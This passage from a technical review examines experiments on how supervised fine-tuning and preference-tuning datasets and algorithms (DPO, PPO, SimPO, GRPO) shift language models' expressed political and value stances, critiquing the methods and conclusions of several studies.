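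Researchers can swap the dataset at either stage. They train copies of the base model on different supervised fine-tuning datasets, then train copies of one tuned model on different preference datasets. Questioning checkpoints saved at regular intervals shows when the answers changed.

Bhatia and colleagues compared different instruction datasets, different preference datasets and three preference-tuning algorithms. Their four base models were Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion.

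### Measuring the size and speed of a shift

Their questions come from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for chatbots. They had GPT-4o rephrase the prompts as questions, grouped the questions by topic, and kept 11 topics on which people's values differ, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. They drew 50 questions from each.

GPT-4o gives three probabilities for each answer: that it supports the topic, is neutral or opposes it. The researchers average these over the answers and questions on a topic to get three numbers that sum to one. To check GPT-4o's labels, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify 25,000 answers, and it chose the same label for 93% of them.

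The *drift magnitude* is the change in one of these numbers between two checkpoints:

$$M_s = v_{t'}(s) - v_t(s)$$

Here v_t(s) is the average probability of stance s at checkpoint t. The *drift time* is the fraction of training steps completed before this probability comes within the 95% interval of its highest or lowest value.

### WildChat against Alpaca

Bhatia and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train one copy of each base model on WildChat and another on Alpaca. For Llama-3-3B, training on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38. Training on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.15.

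These shifts match the data. The researchers retrieved the training examples most similar to their 550 questions and had GPT-4o classify those too. In WildChat, 72.3% were neutral, and in Alpaca, 67% were supportive. Other topics and models followed the same pattern.

The swap therefore shows that the choice of SFT dataset affects the stances a model expresses. It doesn't show that the stances in the data were the reason, because the two datasets differ in nearly everything else:

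| | WildChat | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the prompts | Real users of a chatbot | text-davinci-003, from 175 human-written examples |
| Who wrote the answers | GPT-3.5 | text-davinci-003 |
| Training examples | 255,751 | 46,801 |
| Training steps (three passes) | About 6,000 | About 1,100 |
| Most common stance on the topics | Neutral | Support |

The WildChat models trained for more than five times as many steps as the Alpaca models. This also makes their speeds harder to compare, because drift time is measured as a fraction of each model's own training. Neutrality on immigration neared its peak 9% of the way through WildChat training, which is probably the first checkpoint, since the researchers saved these models every 500 steps. By then the model had trained on 64,000 conversations, more than Alpaca contains.

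"Neutral" is also a loose description of what the WildChat models learned. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of WildChat's neutral examples and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. GPT-3.5 often declined to give opinions, and the models trained on its answers may have learned to decline too. Alpaca's supportive answers could likewise reflect text-davinci-003's tendency to agree rather than any view on immigration.

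An experimenter could separate some of these differences by having GPT-3.5 and text-davinci-003 answer the same prompts. The two training sets would then contain the same questions and the same number of examples, but they would still differ in style as well as stance, since each model has its own way of writing.

### Why ordinary preference data changed less

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the tuned models on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, two widely used preference datasets with 60,908 pairs each in this experiment. An AI model rated the answers in UltraFeedback, and people compared those in HH-RLHF. The researchers conclude that preference tuning on these datasets causes "minimal to no" drift.

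Some of the changes they report for UltraFeedback are larger than that suggests, and the effect is small only compared with the largest changes from SFT. SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and for immigration by 0.18, which is more than the 0.15 that Alpaca had added during SFT. Neutral answers to UltraFeedback-trained models' prompts became less common on all three topics under all three algorithms. With PPO and SimPO, supportive answers replaced them. With DPO, opposing answers replaced them on immigration and climate, and a mix of supportive and opposing answers did on abortion.

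The researchers' explanation for the limited drift is that the better and worse answers in a pair usually express much the same values. They measured this *value gap* as the distance between GPT-4o's stance probabilities for the two answers:

$$\text{value gap} = \sqrt{\sum_{s}\left(p_s^{\text{chosen}} - p_s^{\text{rejected}}\right)^2}$$

The gap is 0 if both answers have the same probabilities, and about 1.41 if one certainly supports the topic and the other certainly opposes it. The gap was very small for most pairs in both datasets. The answers differed more in length, tone and style.

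A small value gap between the preferred and rejected answers gives the model little to learn about values. If both answers support immigration but the preferred one is clearer, training makes the clearer answer more likely and the other less likely. These two adjustments pull in opposite directions on anything the answers share, including their support for immigration. This is a reason to measure the value gap before swapping one preference dataset for another, since two datasets, one known for harmlessness and the other for helpfulness, can leave a model with about the same opinions.

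### Reversing the labels

To find out whether the data or the algorithms limited the drift, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset of paired answers with a large gap between their positions. They collected 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF that related to the 11 topics. For each prompt, they had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write one answer supporting a given position and another opposing it.

The researchers always marked the supporting answer as better in the support arm, and reversed every label in the oppose arm. Both arms therefore contain the same prompts and the same answers from the same model, and differ only in which answer of each pair is marked as better. This removes almost all the differences that complicate the comparison between WildChat and Alpaca.

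The table shows the gap between the two arms in net support for Llama-3-3B, meaning the percentage of supporting answers minus the percentage of opposing ones. The gaps are calculated from the published drift magnitudes. The largest possible gap is 200 points, which would occur if one arm ended with only supporting answers and the other with only opposing ones.

| Topic | PPO after WildChat | PPO after Alpaca | DPO after WildChat | DPO after Alpaca | SimPO after WildChat | SimPO after Alpaca |
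|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 1 | 85 | 177 | 172 | 51 | 49 |
| Climate action | 14 | 99 | 143 | 69 | 38 | 31 |
| Immigration | 11 | 78 | 107 | 85 | 26 | 22 |

With DPO, reversing the labels almost reversed the model's stance on abortion. The researchers report no repeated training runs, but the 177-point gap is far larger than any plausible variation between seeds. The 1-point gap with PPO after fine-tuning on WildChat is indistinguishable from zero.

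The paper's Alpaca columns list identical drift magnitudes for Llama-3-3B and Qwen3-4B on all 11 topics. Two different models would not produce identical results, so at least one set must be a mistake, and the figures listed for Llama may belong to Qwen.

Reversing the preference labels isolates the effect of opinion only if the two answers in each pair differ in nothing else. In one published pair, the question is about debates over reproductive rights. The answer supporting abortion speaks in the first person ("Pro-choice advocates, like myself"), while the opposing answer mostly reports what opponents of abortion argue. A model trained to prefer the supporting answers might therefore learn to declare personal views as well as to support abortion. Checking the pairs for differences in length, hedging and use of the first person would show how common such mismatches are.

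Each arm also combines positions that few people hold together. The support arm trains the model to favour abortion, the death penalty, climate action and religion, so the experiment measures shifts on separate topics, not a move to the left or right. Each arm trains on only one side, which gives a much more consistent signal than a mix of opposing opinions would.

### The DPO objective and its beta parameter

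In DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the model minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big], \qquad \Delta = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is a fixed copy of it from before preference tuning, so Δ is how much training has changed the log-probability of answer y to prompt x. The subscript w marks the better answer of a pair and l the worse one. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the better answer more than that of the worse one, relative to the fixed copy.

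The setting β controls how far the model moves from the fixed copy. Bhatia and colleagues write that a smaller β keeps it closer and a larger one permits stronger updates. The objective implies the reverse. Rafailov and colleagues derive it from the goal of maximising a reward minus β times a penalty for straying, and the best model for that goal is:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

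The reward is divided by β, so a larger β means a smaller change. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the same formula. The effect of β is easy to confuse because some papers, such as *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), multiply the reward by β instead, so that a larger β means a larger change.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the model initially gives both the same probability. Minimizing the DPO loss multiplies the odds of A against B by (0.6/0.4) to the power 1/β. The model then chooses A over B 60% of the time with β at 1, 69% with β at 0.5, and 98% with β at 0.1, the value Bhatia and colleagues used.

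In the label-reversal experiment the preferences are unanimous, so the loss has no such lowest point and keeps falling as the odds grow. The final shift therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on β. The researchers report that varying β confirmed their statement. That could happen in a short run, because the first updates are proportional to β. However, optimisers such as Adam rescale each update, which should remove most of this effect. An experimenter who wants DPO to change a model's opinions less should start by raising β and then check the result.

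### Why PPO, DPO and SimPO gave different results

Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to the penalty for moving away from the SFT model. The penalty surely matters, since weakening it produced larger shifts. But DPO is derived from the same penalised objective, and its penalty weight, β, was 0.1, twice PPO's 0.05. The two settings aren't strictly comparable because PPO's rewards come from a separate model with its own scale, but they give no reason to expect PPO to stay so much closer to the SFT model than DPO did.

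The penalty alone also cannot explain why PPO moved the Alpaca models but not the WildChat ones. PPO learns only from answers the model itself produces, so it can seldom reward an answer that takes a side if the model seldom writes one. After fine-tuning on WildChat, at least 86% of Llama-3-3B's stance probability on abortion was neutral, as the fall in neutral answers under DPO shows. After Alpaca, supporting and opposing answers were both common. This explanation fits climate action less well, because the WildChat model already put at least 40% of its probability on support and PPO still had little effect.

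The researchers claim that DPO amplifies a stance the model already favours but only partly shifts the model toward one it doesn't. In their example, support for immigration rose by 0.53 in the support arm, while opposition rose by 0.46 in the oppose arm (their text calls this second change a rise in support). But for the same model, opposition to abortion rose by 0.90 and support by 0.84, and opposition rose more than support on six of the 11 topics. The results for Qwen3-4B fit the claim better, with support rising more than opposition on nine topics.

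They attribute the partial shift to DPO's updates being strongest when the SFT model already gives the better answer a high probability. But in Rafailov and colleagues' formula for the update, a pair's weight depends on how far the model has moved from the fixed copy. At the first step it hasn't moved, so every pair has the same weight. A simpler explanation is that preference tuning multiplies odds. If it multiplies the odds of a stance by 20, the probability rises from 50% to 95%, but from 5% to only 51%.

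SimPO moved the models less than DPO in every column of the table. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that this is because SimPO stops adjusting the model once the better answer is ahead by the required margin. But in the SimPO loss, a pair that has just reached the margin still has half its maximum weight, and the weight then declines gradually. The researchers also found that varying the margin hardly changed the shifts, though it should have if the margin determined when the model stopped moving.

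DPO's larger shifts could also be due to its learning rate. The researchers trained with DPO at 0.00001 and with PPO and SimPO at 0.0000005, a rate 20 times lower. They took these settings from recommendations in earlier work, which is reasonable for building a good chat model, but the comparison between algorithms is then also a comparison between learning rates. Training each algorithm at several learning rates would help separate the two effects, as would comparing models whose answer probabilities have changed by the same amount from the SFT model's.

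Comparing the support and oppose arms avoids this problem because both arms used the same settings within each algorithm. The evidence that the preferred opinion shifts the model is therefore much stronger than the evidence about which algorithm shifts it most.

### Changing the model, the feedback and the algorithm together

Murthy and colleagues used a crossed design: they trained both Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 on both UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with DPO and with PPO.

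Their questions about what to tell someone who has baked a disappointing cake measure something narrower than political opinion. Each question gave the speaker's true opinion in stars and eight possible remarks, such as a word of praise or its negation. The researchers then fitted a model from psychology in which the speaker weighs three aims:

$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}$$

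The first term measures how well the listener can infer the true rating, the second how good the remark makes the listener feel, and the third how well the remark conveys the impression the speaker wants to make. The weights ω describe the trade-off that a language model's choices imply.

UltraFeedback led to a higher weight on information than HH-RLHF for both starting models, while HH-RLHF generally led to a higher weight on the listener's feelings. The researchers had predicted this direction for UltraFeedback because its ratings reward truthfulness and following instructions, while HH-RLHF emphasises harmlessness. Qwen still kept a higher weight on information than Llama, regardless of the feedback or algorithm. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the two models did not converge after that. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the base model and its pretraining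 data may matter more than the feedback or the algorithm.

The result supports the claim about the starting model better than the claim about pretraining. Both starting models were instruction-tuned versions, so the lasting difference may come from Alibaba's and Meta's own post-training.

Each model also trained on its feedback dataset twice, first through SFT on the better answers and then through preference tuning on pairs of answers. The UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF models therefore differ both in the examples they learned to imitate and in the pairs they learned to rank. SFT strongly shifted the models in the WildChat experiment, so much of the difference here could have arisen before preference tuning. Giving every model the same SFT first would isolate the effect of the preference pairs.

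### One model for each value

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each of 49 values from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its models. They did this for each of four base models from the Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 families.

They first gave each base model the same SFT on 19,748 examples, from which another language model had removed anything relevant to the values. They then searched six public preference datasets for pairs in which one answer was clearly closer to a given value, and collected 4,000 pairs per value with no overlap between values. They trained each copy of the model with DPO on one of these sets. Using equal numbers of pairs and the same value-neutral SFT avoids two weaknesses of the WildChat and Alpaca comparison.

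Most pairs in the usual datasets may differ little in values, but six datasets together contained 196,000 pairs with larger differences. These were enough for 49 values, but there were too few pairs for another 17.

To test the models, the researchers generated 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. They scored each model by how closely its choices followed a value, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a is the base model's score on value v₂ and a′ is its score after training on value v₁, the effect is:

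$$G(v_1, v_2) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A score of 0.5 means training closed half the gap to perfect agreement with v₂, and −1 means the model no longer ever follows v₂. Models consistently moved toward the value they were trained on, but the training also changed how they handled other values.

The similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted these side effects; its rank correlation with G was only 0.05. The similarity between the model's patterns of internal activity when it acted on each value was a better predictor, with a correlation of about 0.45. A researcher who trains a model to favour, say, stricter immigration rules should therefore test opinions that the data never mention, rather than rely on intuition about which ones will stay the same.

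G compares each trained model with the base model, so it includes any effect that preference tuning has regardless of the value. This is easy to correct by subtracting the 49 models' average score on v₂, which leaves the effect of training on v₁ beyond that of training on a typical value. The pairs in one set may still share a feature besides the value, such as longer or more cautious answers. Reversing the labels for each value would have kept the texts the same in both arms, but Liu, Bhatia and colleagues did not do this.

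### The same preferences on different base models

PPO's reward model usually starts out as a language model too, so the choice of starting model may also matter. Christian and colleagues held the preference data fixed and changed the starting model, the reverse of a data swap.

They trained reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same data and settings for both. To find which answers each reward model scored highest, they gave it the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the reward for every token in its vocabulary as an answer. They then compared how the two models ranked words that psychologists associate with individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", and with relationships, such as "love" and "family".

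The Llama reward model ranked the achievement words higher than the Gemma reward model did, and the relationship words lower. On a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the difference was greatest at the start of training, narrowed over the first few checkpoints, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through.

Christian and colleagues also varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 preference pairs. More pairs reduced the difference, but it took around 100,000 to largely offset it. Even then, reward models built on Qwen still differed from those built on Gemma and Llama. The effect of the starting model therefore depends on the amount of preference data, and a comparison on a small dataset mostly reflects differences that existed before preference training.

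The researchers traced the difference further back than Murthy and colleagues could, finding the same contrast in the word probabilities of the purely pretrained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. This makes pretraining a likely source, although the two models also differ in architecture and size. The evidence also concerns single words about achievement and relationships, which are quite different from opinions on policy.

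An experimenter who uses PPO should therefore train every arm's reward model from the same starting model. Otherwise, two arms with identical preference data could receive different rewards for the same answer. Even with a shared starting model, some of the reward model's values will come from its pretraining rather than from the preference data.

### Political lean from data about facts

Preference data can also affect political scores without containing political opinions. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. It started from three sizes of Pythia, a family of base models with public training data, and used four datasets: scientific facts, facts from Wikipedia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and simple facts that language models generated.

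They then used the reward models to score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the left-leaning statements received a higher average reward. This left lean was usually stronger in larger models. Left-leaning statements scored higher on labour unions and renewable energy, while right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes and the death penalty.

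Fulay and colleagues took more precautions than most. They trained each combination five times on different splits of the data and removed the little political content they found. To test whether style was responsible, they trained a simple model that uses only three-word sequences. On the generated facts, this model's political lean was similar to that of the reward models, so style may explain that result. On the other three datasets the leans were not similar, and the researchers do not settle on a cause.

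The experiment has no comparison model trained to reward something other than truth. A reward model's scores are also not meaningful before training, so they can't serve as a baseline. The left-leaning scores could therefore come from rewarding truth, from Pythia's pretraining, or from how GPT-3.5 phrased each side when it wrote the political statements.

The researchers could test this by training another set of reward models on the same pairs with the labels reversed, so that the false statement is marked as better. If rewarding truth produces the left-leaning scores, these models should favour right-leaning statements. If they still favour left-leaning statements, the lean does not depend on which answer the data reward. Even if the lean reversed, the test itself would remain in question, because GPT-3.5 may have written more accurate statements for the left than for the right. To address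 that, people could check the political statements for factual errors and score only the pairs in which both statements are accurate.

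## Varying the proportion of opposing opinions in the data

In the label-reversal experiment by Bhatia and colleagues, all the preferred answers in each arm took the same side. Ordinary training data contain both sides in unequal amounts. In the collections that Ceron and colleagues examined, left-leaning documents make up roughly 62% to 86% of those that lean left or right. An experiment with only one-sided arms doesn't show how a 70:30 mixture affects a model.

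The table shows how three invented models might respond to training on mixtures of answers from two groups. Each figure is the percentage of questions on which the model gives group 1's answer.

| Training answers from group 1 | Model that copies the mixture | Model that exaggerates it | Model that follows the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
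| 70% | 70 | 85 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

An experimenter who used only the 0% and 100% mixtures would get the same results from all three. The mixtures in between show whether the trained model expresses the minority's opinions.

### Small amounts of one-sided data

Earlier experimenters varied the amount of slanted data rather than the balance between opposing opinions. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of about 6,000 instructions on six topics. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 examples at a time, all on one topic and from one side. GPT-4 then labelled the models' answers as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (1). The shifts spread to other topics. For example, fine-tuning on right-leaning answers about race made GPT-3.5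 lean strongly right on science.

Much less data was sometimes enough to shift a model's opinions. Training on 100 left-leaning examples about gender and sexuality moved Llama 2's average score on immigration from near neutral to about −0.7. But 100 right-leaning examples barely changed the score, so the amount of data needed depends on the direction as well as the topic.

Chen and colleagues also mixed 1,000 slanted examples with 10,000 or 52,000 from Alpaca, and the model still shifted substantially. Because the number of slanted examples stayed at 1,000, this shows that unrelated examples do little to cancel slanted ones, but not what opposing examples would do. The test prompt may also have enlarged the shifts, since it asked for a response reflecting "a distinct political ideology" and so could turn a slight lean into a clear one.

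*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes neurons that respond to political fine-tuning on any topic from neurons that respond to only one topic. This distinction may explain why fine-tuning on one topic also shifts a model's opinions on others. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, used a range of ideologies from progressive left to conservative right instead of two opposing sides. They found that fine-tuning could instil these finer positions and that explicit prompts added little.

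### Eleven mixtures of survey answers

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu and colleagues varied the balance itself. They selected OpinionQA questions on which the majority answers of two groups fall on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint:

| Attribute | Group 1 | Group 2 | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Democrats and leaners | Republicans and leaners | 200 |
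| Education | College graduates | High school or less | 156 |
| Religion | Evangelical Protestants | Everyone else | 104 |

Half of each set supplied the training data. The other half tested whether a shift spreads to questions the model has not trained on.

The researchers made 25 rewordings of each training question, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Five were paraphrases, and the other 20 replaced words in those paraphrases with synonyms, sometimes awkwardly ("Please elect the statement that more nearly reflects your personal views"). This gave 2,500 training examples for party. They then built eleven versions of the data, raising the share of examples with group 1's majority answer from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The remaining examples had group 2's majority answer. All eleven versions contain the same questions, so they don't differ in topic, length or style.

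The researchers trained three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, using SFT alone or SFT followed by DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes several answers to each prompt, eight in this case, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward favoured group 1's answer with a probability equal to group 1's share of the mixture. In the main experiment, any stage before the last used a 50:50 mixture, and only the last used an unequal one.

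To test a model, the researchers showed it a question with numbered options and took the most probable number as its answer. The *agreement score* is the share of matched answers that match group 1, and the *amplification score* measures how far agreement exceeds the imbalance in the data:

$$\text{Agr}(p) = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2} \qquad \text{Amp}(p) = \begin{cases} \text{Agr}(p)-p & \text{if } p>0.5 \\ p-\text{Agr}(p) & \text{if } p<0.5 \end{cases}$$

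Here p is group 1's share of the training answers, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gives group 1's and group 2's majority answers, respectively. Suppose 70% of the training answers come from group 1, and the model matches group 1 on 85 of the 100 questions where it matches either group. Its agreement is 0.85 and its amplification is 0.15. Neither measure counts answers that match neither group, which were rare on the training questions but made up 8% to 19% of answers on other questions.

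### Amplification on trained and untrained questions

The table gives amplification in percentage points, averaged over the three models, the three attributes and the eight mixtures from 10% to 90% (excluding 50%).

| Training sequence | Trained questions | Untrained questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15 | −5 |
| SFT, DPO | 17 | −7 |
| SFT, GRPO | 9 | −8 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 13 | −9 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4 | −10 |

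A model that matched the mixture exactly would score 0, one that always gave the majority opinion would score 25, and one that split its answers evenly regardless of the mixture would score −25. On the trained questions, 44 of the 45 combinations of model, attribute and sequence showed amplification. The exception was Qwen3 on education after SFT, GRPO and DPO.

On the untrained questions, agreement still moved in the same direction as the data. Most of the change came between the 30% and 70% mixtures, after which agreement levelled off. The shift was much smaller for education (average amplification of about −15) than for party (about −3) or religion (about −5). Opinions on different issues probably go together more closely within a party than within an education level, so a model can infer more about opinions on one issue from opinions on another.

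The order of the methods also mattered. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO has little effect after DPO because DPO makes the model's answers much less varied. If all eight sampled answers are the same, they earn nearly the same reward, and GRPO changes almost nothing. DPO does not need varied samples, so it still has a strong effect when it comes last.

The researchers repeated the party experiment with three seeds, providing one of the few measurements of how much political answers vary between training runs. The standard deviation of agreement was 1.2 to 7.6 points, depending on the model and sequence. The main pattern appeared with every seed, but a gap of a few points between two runs could be chance. Amplification also persisted when training started from instruction-tuned models. It was stronger on average when the researchers trained all the weights of a smaller Qwen3 model instead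 of using LoRA. General ability did not change systematically with the mixture, so damage to the models is unlikely to explain the results.

### How much of the amplification comes from the scoring

SFT reaches its lowest loss when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data. After training on a 70:30 mixture, an ideal model would give group 1's answer a probability of 70%. The agreement score counts only the most probable answer, so this model would be scored as agreeing with group 1 on almost every question.

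If chance determines which rewordings get which answer, group 1's answer will be in the majority for about 98% of the questions at a 70:30 mixture. A model that copied the data perfectly would therefore have an amplification of 28 points at that mixture. Its average over the eight mixtures would be about 21 points, more than the 15 that SFT produced, so the SFT result is not evidence that the model's probabilities exaggerate the imbalance.

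Liu and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation with a second score, which compares the model's full answer distribution with those of the two groups. Amplification fell, most of all for SFT, but stayed positive. However, the second score can also exaggerate. Suppose 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 answer yes to a question. The training data represent group 1 with yes every time and group 2 with no every time. A model that copies a 70:30 mixture says yes with 70% probability, which is 10 points from group 1 and 30 from group 2. The second score then works out as:

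$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.3-0.1}{2 \times 0.2} = 1$$

A model that reproduced the mixture perfectly would again appear to match group 1 entirely. The researchers show that the two groups' answers to many of the party questions have similar distributions, so this is common. Comparing the average probability of group 1's answer with its share of the training data would avoid this problem.

DPO probably does exaggerate the imbalance in the probabilities themselves. On a scale from 0 (equal probabilities) to 1 (certainty), confidence after training on a 50:50 mixture was below 0.25 with SFT alone but about 0.7 when DPO followed. If a question's 25 rewordings happened to split 14 to 11, the formula for DPO's end point, with this experiment's β of 0.1, would give the more common answer a probability of about 92%.

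GRPO produced less amplification, but its objective also favours exaggeration. With a 70:30 mixture, a model that always gives group 1's answer matches the rewarded answer 70% of the time, while a model that gives group 1's answer 70% of the time matches it only 58% of the time. The low scores after GRPO therefore suggest that training had not converged, rather than that GRPO preserves the balance of opinions.

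The effect on users depends on how the developer sets the software to choose the model's answers. If the software samples from the probabilities, an SFT model with a 70:30 split will give the minority's answer 30% of the time. If it always takes the most probable answer, users will never see the minority's answer.

Amplification largely disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing. GPT-5.4 wrote reasoning for each group's answers, and the models learned from it during SFT and DPO. The mixture still shifted their answers, but agreement stayed close to the mixture's proportions. Perhaps the model settles on a side gradually as it writes, so a 70% preference no longer turns into group 1's answer on almost every question.

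### Whether the models learned opinions or option numbers

The researchers also tested the models with the options in reverse order, still numbered from 1 upwards. In most cases, this reversed the effect of the mixture, so more Democratic training data produced fewer Democratic answers. The models seem to have learned largely which number to give, because a model that had learned an opinion would have chosen the same answer under its new number.

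Replacing the numbers with letters narrowed the range of agreement scores across the mixtures by 0.04 to 0.19 after SFT alone, and usually by 0.31 to 0.60 after the longer sequences. As Liu and colleagues point out, ordinary instruction-tuned models are also sensitive to option order, but that does not make the results easier to interpret as opinions.

A learned preference for higher-numbered options might even explain some of the shift on untrained questions. On 67% of the religion questions used for training, the evangelical majority's answer has the higher number. If the same is true of the other religion questions, a model with only this preference would match evangelicals on about two-thirds of them. The average agreement on those questions was about 20 points from an even split, close to what this preference would produce. Shuffling the options in both training and testing would prevent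 the model from using their numbers, and free-text questions would show whether its opinions had changed.

### Removing an existing skew

A developer who discovers a skew may want to remove it with further training. To test what this requires, Liu and colleagues first used SFT to train Llama 3.1 on each of the eleven party mixtures, producing models whose Democratic agreement ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. They then trained each model further on all eleven mixtures.

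After a second round of SFT, every model agreed equally with the two parties when between 40% and 60% of the new answers were Democratic. With DPO, balanced data barely changed the models' opinions, because DPO measures change from the starting model. The model first trained only on Republican answers became neutral when 70% of the new pairs favoured the Democratic answer. The DPO formula suggests a similar proportion, since cancelling a 99% preference requires about 61% opposing pairs when β is 0.1, and a stronger preference requires more.

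GRPO failed to shift the all-Republican model to neutral even when it rewarded only Democratic answers, presumably because the model hardly ever produced one. When training used both DPO and GRPO, the outcome depended on their order and the base model. With DPO first, 4 of the 11 Llama models and 8 of the 11 OLMo models never reached equal agreement. With GRPO first, 3 Llama models and no OLMo models failed to reach it.

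These comparisons favour SFT for reasons besides the method. Its learning rate was 40 times higher than DPO's and GRPO's. In the longest sequences, the researchers also used the skewed mixture for the first two stages, so the last stage had more skewed training to undo.

A model that firmly gives the Democratic answer to half the questions and the Republican answer to the rest also has an agreement score of 0.5, so anyone who retrains a model to remove a skew should look at the individual questions as well as the average.

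The earlier preference can also come back. In models that a single further training stage had turned from Republican to Democratic, halving that stage's change to the weights switched 59% of the Democratic answers back to Republican ones, compared with 1% in models that had leaned Democratic throughout. Fine-tuning on 40 opposing answers to other questions switched an average of 20% to 39% of answers in models with two training stages and 25% to 84% in models with three, depending on which preferences the models had learned earlier. As in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a small amount of one-sided data noticeably changed answers to questions it did not cover.

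### Passing the skew to student models

Developers often train a smaller *student* model on the answers of a larger *teacher*, which is called distillation. Liu and colleagues tested whether opinions can pass to the student this way even if the teacher answers no opinion questions. They chose pairs of Llama teachers with opposite preferences and had each answer 5,000 questions from one of three collections: sentence puzzles, school and university exam questions, or arithmetic problems. They then trained three small models to reproduce the answers.

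Students of opposite teachers differed in the expected direction on average, but only slightly:

| Model | Gap on trained questions (points) | Gap on untrained questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers (Llama 3.1 8B) | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 5.6 | 3.8 |

"Trained" here refers to the teachers' opinion training. The students inherited between 2% and 9% of the gap on those questions. Chance variation between training runs could produce any single gap of this size. The evidence for transfer is that the average gap was positive for every student, attribute, task collection and teacher sequence, although these averages all draw on the same students.

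A tendency to choose certain option numbers may again explain part of the gap. On the sentence puzzles, where the answers are 1 or 2, opposite teachers differed by up to 65 points in how often they chose 1. A student could learn this tendency and apply it to the survey. But the gap also appeared with lettered exam questions and with arithmetic problems that have no options, so the tendency cannot explain the whole gap.

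Researchers call the transfer of traits through unrelated data *subliminal learning*. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), it works mainly when teacher and student start from the same weights. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) adds that traits can pass between different models if the questions cover a broad range of subjects. The arithmetic problems, unlike the exam questions, don't cover a broad range, so the positive gap with arithmetic is surprising. The experiment is worth repeating with several seeds and with a control like the one in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), in which another student learns from a teacher without the trait.

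### From survey mixtures to ordinary training data

The mixtures use each group's majority answer on every question, so they leave out disagreement within the groups. A model trained only on the Democratic answers learns to give one answer even when Democrats may be split 55 to 45. Sampling the training answers from each group's actual distribution would make the data more realistic and show how much of the shift depends on this simplification.

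Opinions are also far denser in these mixtures than in ordinary data. Every example answers an opinion question, and with 25 rewordings and three passes over the data, each question appears 75 times in training. When Liu and colleagues added up to five exam questions per opinion example, amplification fell only slightly. But they kept all 2,500 opinion examples, just as Chen and colleagues kept all 1,000 slanted examples when they diluted their data. An experimenter could separate the effects of the density and number of opinion examples by keeping the size of the dataset fixed and replacing opinion examples with other text, while holding the balance between the groups at, say, 70:30.

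Training on free text does not always exaggerate the lean of the data. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), Kovač, Perez and colleagues fine-tuned small base models on social media posts, had the models write new posts, and added those posts to the data for the next model. Over repeated rounds, the political lean of the generated posts grew, shrank or reversed, depending on the lean of the human posts.

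## Training on answers and preferences from different countries and groups

Liu and colleagues chose the opinion each of their training answers would express. In ordinary post-training data, people write or rate answers for other reasons, but their opinions may still affect what they write and which answers they prefer. Raters are therefore a plausible source of Western skew, including the shift toward American opinion that Ryan and colleagues found in the chat version of Llama 2. If raters are responsible, training on the judgments of people from other countries should give a model different opinions.

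### Same items or different items

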